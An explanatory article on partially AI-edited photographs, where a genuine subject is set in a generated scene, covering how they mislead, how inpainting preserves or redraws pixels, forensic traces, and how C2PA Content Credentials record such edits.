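# Genuine subjects in fabricated settings: how partly generated photographs deceive, and how they are traced, detected and regulated

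## What a genuine subject in a fabricated setting is

A partial edit generates or alters part of a photograph and leaves the rest as the camera recorded it. For example, somebody loads a photograph of a car in its owner's driveway into an AI image editor, keeps the car, and asks for everything else to become a wet road junction at night, with a second car a few metres away and its front crushed in. The first car is genuine, with the same number plate, roof rack and scratched door as in the original photograph, but the junction does not exist and the crash never happened.

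The car is the *preserved region* of this picture, the part kept from the original photograph. The junction, the rain and the wreck make up the *generated region*, the part an AI model produced. Neither "real" nor "AI-generated" describes the whole picture accurately, because the first implies that the crash happened and the second implies that the car doesn't exist.

### Five claims in one photograph

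Someone who offers a photograph as a record claims, mostly without saying so, that the subject existed, looked as shown, and was in that place at that time, while the events shown were happening. An ordinary photograph of a car on a street supports all these claims together, because light from the car and the street reached the sensor in the same fraction of a second. After a partial edit, what the camera recorded still supports some of the claims but not others, and often nothing visible in the picture shows which.

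For the car at the junction, the first claim is true. The second is nearly true, though an editor may relight the car to suit the night scene, which shifts its colours and reflections. The third is false. The fourth is hard to call true or false, because the owner may have taken the driveway photograph on the evening of the supposed crash. The date would then be right, even though the car was never at the junction that evening. The fifth is false, and it is usually the claim that the money or the reputation depends on.

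Researchers classify false images in similar ways. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of misinformation claims from 135,838 fact checks, divides false context mainly into date or time, location, identity and circumstance. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed list of twelve errors to test software that checks pictures against outside evidence. The car at the junction has two of these errors, "geographic displacement", where the place is wrong, and "invented action", where a real subject takes part in an event that did not occur.

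The test by Wang and colleagues also shows that an AI-generated picture can be factually correct. Of the 3,114 images they count as factually supported, 2,073 are AI-generated. The researchers made these by having a model depict situations that reference material had already established.

### Replaced settings and added events

The junction picture is a *replaced setting*, a partial edit that keeps the subject and replaces everything around it. In an *added event*, the editor keeps a real scene and adds something that did not happen, such as damage or fire. If the forger had left the car in its driveway and edited in a caved-in door, only the damage would have been fake.

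Reported cases include both added events and replaced settings. In motor insurance, the added event seems to be the usual form. According to Martin (2026), in *Fraude à l'assurance auto*, fraudsters generally start with a genuine photograph of an undamaged vehicle and insert the damage. Allianz UK (2026) describes a claim for a flooded kitchen that had never flooded. Replaced settings are suited to lying about where somebody or something was. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (Uluirmak and Kurban, 2026) lists false alibis and misattributed locations or events among their uses.

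An editor can also take things out, so not every partial edit is one or the other. *Can you spot the fake claim?*, a demonstration for insurers by the analytics company SAS, includes a photograph in which AI has added windscreen damage to a real yellow car. The damage is an added event, but the editing also changed the number plates and removed the bystanders, who might have been witnesses.

A preserved region still depicts the same thing, but its pixels may have changed. Many current editors work from a typed instruction, and Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing the Edit* that these regenerate the whole image even when only one thing in it changes. The car looks the same and sits at the same angle, but its pixels are new. To account for this, Uluirmak and Kurban keep two maps of each edited picture. One marks the content that somebody meant to change, and the other marks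 every pixel whose value moved by more than ten grey levels. If the software relights the subject, the second map covers the subject too.

### How this differs from other false images

When a real photograph has a false caption, only the words are false. For example, somebody takes an old picture of a genuine crash and says it happened yesterday or in another town. A checker who finds the original publication can usually settle the matter. Deleting the caption from the junction picture would not remove the falsehood, because the false place and the false event are in the image itself.

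A face swap, unlike a replaced setting, keeps the scene and the body but changes who appears in it. Dufour and colleagues note that "deepfake" meant a face swap when a Reddit user coined the word in 2017; people now apply it to almost any synthetic media. A wholly generated image has no preserved region, because no part of it comes from a photograph of the scene.

| Kind of image | It existed | It looked like this | It was here | At this time | While this happened |
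| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced setting | true | true, apart from any relighting | false | the date may be right | false |
| Added event | true | true, apart from any added damage | true | the date may be right | false |
| Real photograph, false caption | true, though the caption may misname it | true | false if the caption misstates the place | false if the caption misstates the date | false if the caption misstates the event |
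| Face swap | true of the person named | true of the face at most | true only of the person replaced | true only of the person replaced | true only of the person replaced |
| Wholly generated image | no recording | no recording | no recording | no recording | no recording |

The last row's category has no sharp boundary, because image generators now accept photographs as references. Google's Nano Banana Pro takes up to fourteen and can keep five characters consistent from one picture to the next, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators and visual evidence. A model that redraws the car from a dozen reference photographs produces a likeness of a real car in a pose that no camera recorded. The result is closer to a very good drawing than to a partial edit, but a viewer who recognises the car can't easily tell the difference.

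The large counts of false images have no separate category for partial edits, so it is hard to say how common they are. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) sorted about 66,000 image-related notes, dated January 2021 to January 2026, from Community Notes, the system through which X users attach corrections to posts they think misleading. Of the images, 60.2% were authentic but miscaptioned, 23.3% edited and 16.3% AI-generated. A real car with a generated dent could be counted as either "edited" or "AI-generated", depending partly on the note writer's wording. The survey by Dufour and colleagues has the same problem, since its category for AI images includes those that a model generated "in whole or in part". Both datasets do indicate that a plain false caption was the most common trick.

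### Why the true part matters

People check the details of a picture that they can verify. A claims handler compares a car's number plate with the policy, a neighbour recognises the car, and an image search finds other photographs of it with the same roof rack and scratch. These checks succeed and so seem to confirm the whole picture, but they test only whether the car exists and looks as it does there.

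A matching plate should confirm very little, because the plate would match whether the crash happened or somebody pasted the car into a crash that had not. An observation that is about equally likely either way gives no reason to believe one story over the other. Wang and colleagues apply this principle in their test, where a shared person or place alone is not enough for a verdict, because the material a search finds may concern a different activity or year.

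Real details can make the generated region more credible too. Some generators search the web for reference material before they draw, and Wu and colleagues observe that such a model may put a real street sign into a picture of an incident that never happened. The correct sign makes the false claim harder to spot. They also warn against treating the number of pictures as independent evidence. If a forger produces three views of the junction from one driveway photograph, the views will agree about the car because they share a source.

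Examining the image more closely is also of limited help to a checker. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to judge from the image alone whether the situation it showed was factually supported. Its accuracy, averaged over true and false images, was 75.87%, where guessing would give 50%, but it scored only 3.67% for supporting its verdict with sufficient evidence. With tools for searching the web and comparing reference images, its accuracy rose only slightly, to 78.13%, while its evidence score rose to 50.49%. These were mostly generated test images rather than partial edits in circulation, so the figures may not carry over exactly, but the gap between judging an image correctly and justifying that judgment is large.

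A match can also expose a forgery if it is the same photograph before it was altered. Allianz UK caught one false claim because its investigators found the same photograph of a van on the owner's business page, without the crack in the bumper. That was close to proof that the crack had been added, whereas a different photograph of the van would have confirmed only that the van existed.

### What generation changed

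The practice predates AI. Soviet retouchers airbrushed Nikolai Yezhov out of a 1937 photograph with Stalin after Yezhov fell from favour. The maker of the "Tourist Guy" hoax, which spread after the attacks of September 2001, added an airliner to a 1997 photograph of a man on top of the World Trade Center. The hoax added a false event to a photograph of a real man in a real place.

More people can now put a genuine subject in a fabricated setting, and the parts fit together better. Thomson, McKeown and colleagues (2025) write in *Exploring Dataset Diversity for GenAI Image Inpainting Localisation in Digital Forensics* that image tampering now requires no prior expertise, and Uluirmak and Kurban call background replacement a one-click operation. A subject lit from the left in a scene lit from the right, or a colour cast that stopped at the subject's outline, used to reveal a cut-and-paste composite.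 Software now relights the subject and matches its colours to the new scene, so those mismatches are becoming weaker evidence. Low prices also let a forger make many versions and keep the best one, or ask the editing software in plain language to repair whatever looks wrong. Wu and colleagues note that published prices measure access to these tools, not how often people abuse them.

### Tools for tracing a picture

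An investigator who suspects a partial edit can turn to three kinds of technical evidence. Content Credentials are signed records that give the signer's account of a file's origin and edits, written to the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels that matching software can read, such as SynthID, which Google developed and OpenAI also uses. Finding one suggests that a participating company's AI tool produced or processed the image. If a file has neither, the investigator can fall back on a detector, which is software that looks for traces of generation or editing in the pixels and scores how likely the image is to be generated or manipulated.

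All three concern the file. Wu and colleagues stress that valid credentials can document how an image was made without verifying that the event in it occurred. Partial edits add another difficulty, because knowing that AI was involved in the junction picture doesn't establish whether it made the car, the crash or only the rain.

### Most partial edits are harmless

Nobody has counted partial edits, but most are surely harmless, because ordinary software makes them routinely. Video-call programs blur or replace the room behind the speaker. Phone galleries erase strangers from holiday pictures. A shop photographs a lamp against a white wall and shows it in a living room that doesn't exist. Colleagues who see a beach behind the speaker on a call do not conclude that she is there, so she is making no false claim about where she is.

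The size of an edit is a poor guide to its harm. Nguyen and colleagues contrast a swapped dessert with a removed warning sign, and only the missing sign matters if people believe the picture. They sort the plausible purposes of an edit into seven classes, including privacy, commerce, humour and misinformation. Two human reviewers examined 200 edits and agreed on the main purpose of 79% of them.

Labels do not remove the need for that judgement. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) warns that a visible "AI-generated" mark encourages people to treat synthetic as a synonym for false, which would be a mistake in the case of the shop and its lamp. Nor does a label make a false claim harmless. In a Chinese case that Wu and colleagues recount, the authorities detained the publisher of a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing even though the post carried an AI label. The same image of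 the car at the junction could be an innocent storyboard for a road-safety film, but submitting it in a claim file would be fraud.

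## How the subject is kept while its surroundings are generated

Editing software moves the car from its driveway to a night-time junction by separating the car's pixels from the rest of the photograph, generating a new scene around them and blending the two. Some software copies the car's recorded pixels into the finished picture unchanged, while other software redraws the car.

### From outline to finished picture

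A segmentation model, which sorts an image's pixels into objects, first outlines the car by producing a map with a 1 for every pixel of the car and a 0 everywhere else. An inpainting model fills the area marked 1, so the software inverts the map to create a mask that protects the car. To add damage, such as a caved-in door, the forger skips the inversion and marks only the door.

The forger then describes the junction in a text prompt, and the inpainting model fills the masked region with content that fits both the prompt and the car. Most such models are latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed form of the picture called the latent. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, write the process as:

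output = D(ReverseDiffusion(E(x), M))

- x is the original photograph, a grid of pixels with three colour values each.
- M is the mask, with a 1 where the model may change the picture and a 0 where it should keep it.
- E is the encoder, which compresses x into the latent. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the latent is an eighth as wide and an eighth as high as the photograph, with four numbers per cell. A photograph of 512 × 512 pixels shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.
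- ReverseDiffusion starts from random noise in the masked part of the latent and removes the noise in steps, typically a few dozen. The prompt steers this stage, though the formula doesn't show it.
- D is the decoder, which expands the finished latent into a full-size picture.

The model needs the whole picture at this stage, including the car, so that the road meets the tyres and the scene runs smoothly up to the car's outline. But the decoder draws every pixel of the output, so the output contains a redrawn car. Software can put the recorded car back with one more line of arithmetic:

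final = M × generated + (1 − M) × original

Here "generated" is the output of the first formula and "original" is x. The software does the sum separately for each pixel and each colour. Take three pixels on a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white):

| | Inside the car door | On the car's outline | On the ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Original | 120 | 124 | 180 |
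| Generated | 117 | 60 | 30 |
| Final | 120 | 92 | 30 |

On the door, M is 0, so the generated value drops out and the pixel returns to the 120 that the camera recorded. On the ground, dark, wet road replaces pale concrete. The pixel on the outline gets half of each value: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 124 = 92. A strict mask contains only 0s and 1s, but software often blurs its edge, which is called feathering, so that the car doesn't look cut out.

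Much more of the original photograph survives when an editor takes this restoring step. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 271,788 inpainted images for testing forensic software, includes both a restored and a fully redrawn version of many edits. In one example, where the prompt was "skis", the fully redrawn version also has subtle changes in a person's teeth, sunglasses and beard, all outside the area masked for editing.

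Restoring the original pixels can leave a visible mismatch. SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, discolours the entire picture, so the restored pixels stand out. Mareen and colleagues found this so noticeable that they left restored SDXL images out of their collection.

A car photographed by day also looks wrong at a junction by night, even if its outline is neat. A harmoniser, a network that adjusts a pasted subject's colours to its new background, can correct a mild mismatch. A relighting model redraws the light falling on the subject. Both change the pixels that the restoring step would keep. A forger who keeps the original pixels also keeps the original light, including any reflection of the driveway in the windscreen. Added events rarely involve this trade-off, since the dented door stays in the light of the original photograph.

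### Why pixels outside the mask change

Even if the model leaves the car's part of the latent unchanged, the decoded car differs from the one the camera recorded, because the autoencoder loses fine, noise-like detail when it compresses the picture and rebuilds it.

Nebioglu and colleagues explain the loss by treating a photograph as the sum of a meaningful signal and random sensor noise. On an evenly painted door, the signal might be a steady brightness of 120, while the camera records 118, 123, 119 and 120 in four neighbouring pixels. The latent can store the even brightness but not the exact noise. The decoder is trained to minimise squared error, so it learns to smooth out the noise it cannot reproduce. Its best guess is 120 for every pixel, which gives an average squared error of 3.5. Adding random noise of the same strength would double the expected error to 7, because the added noise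 would not line up with the real noise.

The general form of the argument splits the variation in a photograph x into two parts, where z is its latent:

variance of x = variance of (the average of x given z) + average of (the variance of x given z)

The decoder's output approximates the average of the original image x given its encoding z, so it loses the details of x that differ from that average, including the sensor noise. This noise is strongest in the image's high frequencies, its finest patterns, so the rebuilt picture has less power there than the original.

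The argument depends on the latent carrying almost no information about the noise, which Nebioglu and colleagues' measurements support but don't guarantee. Modern autoencoders are also trained on more than squared error, including goals that reward realistic texture. Random detail is still lost, partly because a latent with an eighth of the image's width and height has little room for it. Over whole images, the error from a round trip through the autoencoder correlated at 0.94 with the amount of fine detail in the original, so a photograph of a car on gravel should be reproduced less accurately than one of a car against a plain wall.

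To find out how much of the damage comes from encoding and decoding, the researchers measured the spectral shift in the unedited area, which is the change in its balance of coarse and fine patterns. Full inpainting gave a distance of 18.4 from the original. Encoding and decoding without any generation gave 17.9, or 97.3% of that distance. Running the diffusion stage with the latent frozen raised the figure only to 18.2, and restoring the original pixels brought it to zero. This estimate comes from Stable Diffusion-type models, and other designs alter the unedited area to different degrees. On a separate measure of leftover change outside the mask, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 2.41, SDXL 2.18 and the newer FLUX.1 Fill 1.63. FLUX.1 keeps sixteen numbers per latent cell instead of four, so it can hold more detail.

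RePaint, which works directly on pixels and has no autoencoder, scored zero. But it is far too slow for a consumer app. It took about nine minutes on a 256 × 256 image, while a latent model took less than thirty seconds on larger images using the same processor.

The changes are subtle, but they add up over a large area. In an ordinary inpainted picture, 43% of the total pixel change lay outside the region the editor was supposed to alter. Faces changed measurably even when the mask didn't touch them. A face-recognition model scored the redrawn face's similarity to the original at 0.912, where an identical face scores 1. A person would probably still recognise the face, even though it is no longer the one the camera recorded.

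The loss also affects a classic forensic test. Every camera sensor has slight irregularities that leave a fixed, faint pattern in its photographs, and investigators use this pattern to link a picture to a camera. Nebioglu and colleagues found that ordinary inpainting destroyed the pattern across the whole picture, and that restoring the original pixels brought it back exactly in the unedited area. Investigators could therefore match the restored car at the junction to its owner's phone, but that match, like a matching number plate, would not show that the crash happened.

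### What survives of the subject on four routes

The oldest method is to paste the subject onto another real photograph. Uluirmak and Kurban made thousands of background replacements this way for their forensic benchmark, without an image generator. A car, for example, can be copied into a photograph of a real junction taken on another occasion. The forger has to find a photograph with a suitable camera angle and light, and some of the benchmark's composites look unnatural because the lighting or perspective doesn't match. Harmonising the colours helps, but it alters the subject.

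Inpainting the surroundings and then restoring the original subject removes the need for a suitable background photograph, since the model draws a junction to fit the car. Uluirmak and Kurban generated the background, then pasted the subject back with a feathered mask. They discarded any picture in which the typical error between the subject's interior and the original exceeded about 4.5 grey levels out of 255, ignoring the outermost three pixels of the subject.

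Even this "exact" preservation has limits. The researchers first shrank each photograph to at most 768 pixels on its longer side, so the subject matched the shrunken copy rather than the camera's file. Saving a picture as a JPEG changes the pixel values again. It is therefore more useful to distinguish subjects whose pixels come from the recording through ordinary resizing and compression from subjects that a model has redrawn.

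For relighting, the same benchmark uses IC-Light, a model that generates a background and lights the subject to match. The subject keeps its identity and shape, and the number plate should stay legible, but its shading, colours and highlights now come from the model. Uluirmak and Kurban did not restore the original pixels here, because that would have undone the new lighting. A relit photograph of a car is poor evidence of anything that depends on shade or surface, such as whether a dark patch on the bumper is a dent or a shadow.

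Instruction-driven editors need no mask. A user uploads a photograph of a car in a driveway and types "put this car at a wet junction at night". The editor then redraws the whole picture, so it can also change the car. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) compares images pixel by pixel before and after such edits. In its examples, Qwen-Image-Edit, an open editor, visibly altered a fox in one picture and a woman's appearance in another, although the instructions called for neither change. *SR-Edit* (2026) calls this problem drift, which can affect textures, backgrounds and a person's identity even when the requested edit succeeds.

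Researchers are trying to reduce drift without going back to hand-drawn masks. *SR-Edit* uses the model's own output to work out which areas the edit needed to change, then steers the generation to keep the rest. Tighter control can make an editor follow instructions less well. *Rethinking Where to Edit* reports that applying a rival method, GRAG, to Qwen-Image-Edit lowered the editor's score for following instructions by 3.49 points. The paper's own method avoided that loss, but it can leave artefacts that look like bad stitching when the model's new layout doesn't line up with the old one.

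### How editors behaved in late 2026

Adobe's Generative Fill, the inpainting tool in Photoshop, is the clearest case of a commercial editor that restores the original photograph outside the edited area. Mareen and colleagues used it in early 2024 and found that it inserts the generated area into the photograph with a gradient border. Nebioglu and colleagues still listed it in 2026 among the tools that preserve the unedited area, and detectors responded to its output almost exactly as they did to pictures whose unedited areas the researchers had restored themselves. Diffusers, a popular open-source library, returns a fully redrawn picture by default but restores the unedited area if the user switches on one option.

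OpenAI's image editors redraw the whole picture, including the parts the user wants to keep. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, current in December 2026, tells developers who need part of an image to stay pixel-identical to "composite the approved edit into the original", which means doing the restoring step by hand. Its demonstration asks the model to recolour one vase in a kitchen, then advises the reader to check the rest of the picture for other changes. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* warns that repeated edits can alter details the user meant to keep. It also gives an output limit of about 8.3 million pixels, so a twelve-megapixel phone photograph cannot come back at its original size or with all its original pixels.

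OpenAI's interface accepts a mask, but unlike a mask in Photoshop, it has not reliably confined edits to the selected area. A user in the forum thread *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api* quotes the company's documentation for GPT-Image-1, which says that the model treats the mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. In another thread, *Gpt-image-1 problems with mask edits*, a reply apparently from OpenAI staff said that the model handled masks in blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and sometimes regenerated most of the image. Newer models edit more precisely than GPT-Image-1, but the 2.6 guide still advises compositing, which would be unnecessary if the model left unmasked pixels unchanged.

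The evidence on Google's editors is less direct. *ManipShield* (2025) classes the company's Nano Banana as a model that makes global edits from text commands, which suggests that it redraws the whole image. In *MIEScore* (2026), people rated twelve editors on how well they preserved the important attributes of the source images, and Nano Banana's successor, Nano Banana Pro, was among the three most consistent, with GPT-Image-2 and Wan2.7-Image. But raters judge whether a subject looks the same, so a picture could get full marks even if every pixel had changed. The ratings also don't show whether Google's consumer apps paste any of the original photo back in afterwards.

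It is harder still to tell whether phone gallery apps restore the original subject or redraw it. Uluirmak and Kurban tested no commercial editors. Anyone with both the original and the edited file can check a particular app by aligning them and subtracting one from the other. If the app restored the subject, the difference within that area will be zero, or a faint scatter if the app saved a JPEG. If the app redrew the subject, the differences will follow its edges and textures. An investigator with only the edited file cannot run this check and has to look for traces left by the app's processing, which many detectors confuse with the edit.

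The table gives the traces in a picture as it leaves the editor. Later resizing, screenshots and compression can weaken all of them.

| Route | Subject | Background | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pasting onto another real photograph | Recorded pixels, including camera noise; colours shift if software harmonises them | Recorded pixels from another occasion, often resized, with different noise and compression | A cut or feathered edge; light, perspective or grain may not match |
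| Inpainting with the subject restored | Recorded pixels, including camera noise and the original light | Generated, with the smoothed fine detail of an autoencoder | A narrow band that mixes both sources; camera noise stops there |
| Relighting the subject | Recognisable shape and identity; new shading and colours; the camera's noise is lost | Generated, with the same autoencoder traces as the subject | Little or no mismatch in light, and no pasted edge |
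| Instruction-driven redrawing | A close likeness with new pixels throughout; small details may drift | Generated by the same process as the subject | No pasted edge and no change in noise from one side to the other |

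## How Content Credentials record a partial edit

An investigator with only the edited file cannot compare it with the original, but the file may contain a record of the edit. Content Credentials give cameras and editing software a common format for that record. A camera can sign a record when it photographs the car in the driveway, and editing software can add another when it generates the junction. The format can hold nearly everything an investigator would want to know about the junction picture, including the outline of the car, but most of that detail is optional. A record with very little in it can still pass every check.

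### Assertions, claim and signature

The smallest unit of the record is an assertion, a single statement about the file, such as which camera took it or which edit somebody made. In its technical specification, C2PA describes how software turns assertions into a signed record:

1. The software writes the assertions, including a list of actions such as opening, cropping or editing a file.
2. It computes a hash of the image file and stores it in another assertion. A hash is a number of fixed length calculated from a file's bytes. If a single pixel changes, so does the hash.
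3. It computes a hash of each assertion and lists these hashes in a document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate identifying the signer.

The assertions, the claim and the signature together form a manifest, which usually sits inside the image file. The signature directly covers only the claim, but the hashes extend its protection to the rest. If somebody deletes the word "generated" from an assertion, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and repainting a pixel causes a similar mismatch between the image and its hash. A forger could calculate new hashes, but that would change the claim, and the forger has no key to sign the changed version.

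C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts to issue certificates for hardware and software. A manifest therefore typically names a camera maker or software company, and may not name the person who made the picture. The time an editor records for an action is also only the editor's own claim. A manifest can include a separate timestamp from an outside authority, which proves that the signature existed by that time. For the driveway photograph, this timestamp would give the latest date the camera could have taken it.

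### The chain of ingredients

When editing software opens a photograph that already has a manifest, it should keep the old manifest in the file, add a new one and link the two by a hash. The new manifest lists the photograph as an ingredient, with one of three relationships. A *parent* is the file that was opened and changed, and a manifest can have only one. A *component* is a file placed into the picture. An *input* is anything supplied to a process such as an AI model, for example a text prompt or a reference image.

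The camera's manifest contains the hash of the driveway photograph, but the edited file no longer contains that photograph. A checker can confirm that the camera signed a record of some picture, but cannot recalculate that picture's hash. Only the newest manifest has a hash that the checker can compare with the file in hand. So the camera's signature does not prove that the car at the junction came from the camera. To conclude that it did, the checker has to trust the editor that linked the two manifests, or obtain the original photograph.

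The chain can also contain useful evidence. C2PA advises software to keep a thumbnail (a small copy) of each ingredient, protected by the signature. A claims handler who opened the full record of the junction picture might see the car in its driveway.

### A manifest for the junction picture

Suppose that the owner's camera signed the original photograph and that the owner then replaced the driveway in an editor that supports the standard. A real manifest is longer and written for machines, but its main contents would look like this:

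```
MANIFEST 1, signed by the camera maker
  action:         created
    source type:    digitalCapture
  file hash:      hash of driveway.jpg

MANIFEST 2, signed by the editor's maker
  ingredient:     driveway.jpg
    relationship:   parentOf
    manifest:       link to manifest 1, with its hash
    thumbnail:      small copy of driveway.jpg
  action:         opened
    ingredient:     driveway.jpg
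  action:         edited
    when:           2026-11-14, 21:05 UTC
    software:       Example Editor 3.1
    source type:    compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia
    changes:
      shape:          polygon, in percent of width and height
      points:         (22,50) (33,37) (56,36) (70,51) (70,72) (22,72)
      inside:         false
      description:    "Background generated with AI"
  file hash:      hash of junction.jpg
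```

Every standard manifest must begin its history with either "created" or "opened". The camera uses "created" because no earlier file existed. The editor uses "opened" and lists the driveway photograph as the parent. "Edited" is a general term for changes that affect what a picture means, and the source type under it shows that AI was used. The polygon traces the car, and because "inside" is false, the change applies to everything outside the polygon.

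This record of a replaced setting is nearly perfect, but it contains no mention of a crash, so a reader has to infer that a generated background means a generated accident. C2PA intended this. Under one of its guiding principles, the specification should provide a way to check whether a record is well formed, belongs to the file and is free from tampering, but not whether the file's history is good or bad.

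The prompt would reveal more. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper for software developers, shows how to store a prompt as an input ingredient. A record containing the words "wet road junction at night, wrecked car in front" would settle most questions about the claim. But prompts can contain personal information, so C2PA advises developers to get the user's consent before including them.

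### Three values for AI content

The source type is the main field through which software recognises AI content. Its values come from a vocabulary kept by the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry. The white paper lists three for generative AI:

| Value | Meaning | Does it fit the junction picture? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model created the whole file, without existing media as a main input | No, because the car comes from a photograph |
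| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model augmented, corrected or enhanced the file, for example by adding generated imagery to a photograph | Yes |
| compositeSynthetic | The file mixes several elements, at least one of them generated | Yes |

C2PA doesn't follow these definitions strictly in its own examples. In one example, an editor removes a tree from the background of a photograph, and the action has the value compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, as the definitions suggest. But in another, an AI tool opens an existing file and enhances it, and that action has the value trainedAlgorithmicMedia, which is supposed to mean that a model created everything.

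The two can reasonably be reconciled. Because the field belongs to an action, the value could describe only what that action contributed. A generated background is wholly generated, even if the finished picture isn't. However, the published definition refers to the whole asset, so software that displays credentials may well label the whole picture as generated.

A viewer (a program or website that displays credentials) might show "AI-generated" whenever it finds trainedAlgorithmicMedia. That label would appear on a picture made entirely from a prompt. It would also appear on the junction picture if the editor had followed C2PA's enhancement example, and a reader might conclude that the car didn't exist. Even a family photograph would get the label if an AI tool had reduced the noise, because C2PA's specification gives noise reduction as a typical enhancement.

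A viewer can avoid this by reading two more entries. If the history starts with "opened" and the parent is a camera photograph, "photograph edited with AI" is a more accurate label, whichever of the three values the editor chose.

### One picture, two histories

Even careful software can describe the junction picture in more than one way. The owner might open the photograph of the car and generate a background around it. Or the owner might generate an empty junction first and place the car on top. The finished pictures could be identical, pixel for pixel, while their manifests differ:

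| | Photograph with an AI edit | Generated background with a photograph placed on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First action | opened | created |
| Parent | the driveway photograph | none |
| Next action | edited | placed |
| Component | none | the driveway photograph |
| Source type | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, on the edit | trainedAlgorithmicMedia, on the creation |
| Likely short label | "Edited with AI" | "AI-generated" |

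Both histories are true. They differ in which file came first, which has little bearing on whether the picture deceives anyone. C2PA also allows a mixture, in which the editor opens the photograph and places a generated background into it as a component. The white paper includes a sample entry for this case, "Generative Background Photo". If the background has no manifest of its own, the editor can still declare it as generated, but the reader must then rely on the editor's declaration.

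The relationship a manifest records between a photograph and the finished picture could also help an investigator tell whether an editor redrew the subject. C2PA recommends recording reference images as inputs, so if a manifest lists the driveway photograph only as an input, an investigator should not expect any of its original pixels to survive. If the manifest lists it as a parent or a component, some of them might. This works only if editors assign the relationship carefully, and an editor that redraws everything can still plausibly describe its work as opening and editing a photograph.

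### Marking everything except the car

The record's "changes" field addresses partial edits most directly. It holds a list of regions of interest, C2PA's name for marked areas of a file. In version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026), a region can be a rectangle, a circle or a polygon. Editors can give the coordinates in pixels or percentages, and percentages still work after the picture is resized. Viewing software could then shade the marked area to show people which part came from a model.

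An added event is easy to mark. In one of the white paper's examples, a polygon with five corners outlines a generated vehicle in the foreground of a scene. The wrecked second car could be marked the same way.

The region for a replaced setting must cover everything except the subject. The specification has no phrase for this, but its optional "inside" field indicates whether the region lies inside or outside the shape. An editor can draw a polygon around the car and set "inside" to false, as in the manifest above.

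The shape affects how accurate the result is. If the editor instead uses a rectangle that takes up 30% of the picture, and the car fills 60% of the rectangle, the other 40% of the rectangle is generated road and sky, so 12% of the whole picture is generated but not marked. A polygon can follow the bodywork but cannot have holes, so any of the new scene visible through the car's windows would also go unmarked. The editor can fix that by listing the windows as further changed regions.

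Edits that keep two subjects are harder to record. If the owner is standing a few steps from the car and the editor keeps both, it might list "everything outside the car" and "everything outside the owner" as changed. Together these regions cover the whole picture, because the first includes the owner and the second includes the car. The editor could instead put both shapes into a single region, but C2PA notes that it has not defined how a viewer should use a combination of shapes or other ranges. The safest method at present is probably to outline the generated parts themselves, using as many polygons as needed.

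An exact mask would avoid these approximations, and C2PA can record one. The white paper mentions masks among the model inputs that software should record as ingredients. But many editing tools also alter pixels outside the mask, and unless they restore the original pixels, a strictly accurate region would cover the entire image.

C2PA recommends recording the edited region but doesn't require it, because some tools don't work within clear boundaries and would have nothing precise to record. A manifest without this field is still valid. The specification then treats the changed area as undefined, so a missing region is not evidence that the edit was small or that it covered the whole image.

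Developers can record edited regions with the open-source C2PA library, whose actions code imports a ready-made type for regions of interest, as docs.rs' *c2pa 0.79.5* shows. It is much less clear how many commercial editors fill in this field, or whether any large platform displays it. Public descriptions of two products suggest that they provide coarser information. Adobe says its credentials contain a general list of edit types, such as colour and cropping changes, with previews of the ingredients. Sony launched a checking service for photographs in December 2026, and a sample report in GadgetBond's *Sony launches Camera Verify to prove photo authenticity* (2026) displays the phrases "Camera captured" and "No AI edit". Those phrases would suit an untouched photograph but would be little help with the junction picture, where a reader needs to know which part the camera captured.

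### When the record goes missing

Forgers have a reason to remove manifests, but most manifests probably disappear through routine handling. In its guidance for developers, C2PA acknowledges that platforms routinely remove or corrupt metadata, especially social media sites that resize and recompress pictures. Adobe's *C2PA metadata in AI Assistant*, a help page for its marketing software, explains that cropping also normally erases the credentials, because it recreates the pixels. Adobe's tool therefore reads them before the crop and attaches a rebuilt record afterwards. A screenshot loses the record too, because it is a new file with no history.

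Missing credentials are weak evidence of anything, because genuine photographs often lose them and most cameras never attached any.

C2PA lets people keep a second copy of the manifest in an online repository and find it from the picture alone. An invisible watermark can contain an identifier that leads to the manifest, whereas SynthID's watermark marks content as coming from AI. People can also find the manifest using a fingerprint, a compact description of how the picture looks. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint stays nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses the file, so a search can find close matches. Both methods work only if somebody has stored the manifest in a repository, which is voluntary.

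A photograph of a car with a generated dent looks almost the same as the photograph without it, so a fingerprint search might return the record of the undamaged car. A claims handler who compares the two pictures can then discover the fraud, but software that attaches the retrieved record automatically would make the forged picture look authentic. C2PA recommends that a person review anything found by fingerprint, which seems essential when an edit adds an event that never happened.

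### Vague entries and tools that record nothing

In August 2023, a Photoshop user replaced a photograph's background with Generative Fill. The resulting credentials listed opening the file, changing its orientation and "other edits", according to the user's post in *Content Credentials Not Registering Generative Fill Edits* (2023). An Adobe employee replied that the beta version did not yet support recording AI use in credentials. By September 2025, the Canadian Association for Photographic Art's *AI Tool Guidelines* (2025) listed Generative Fill among the Photoshop tools that add credentials.

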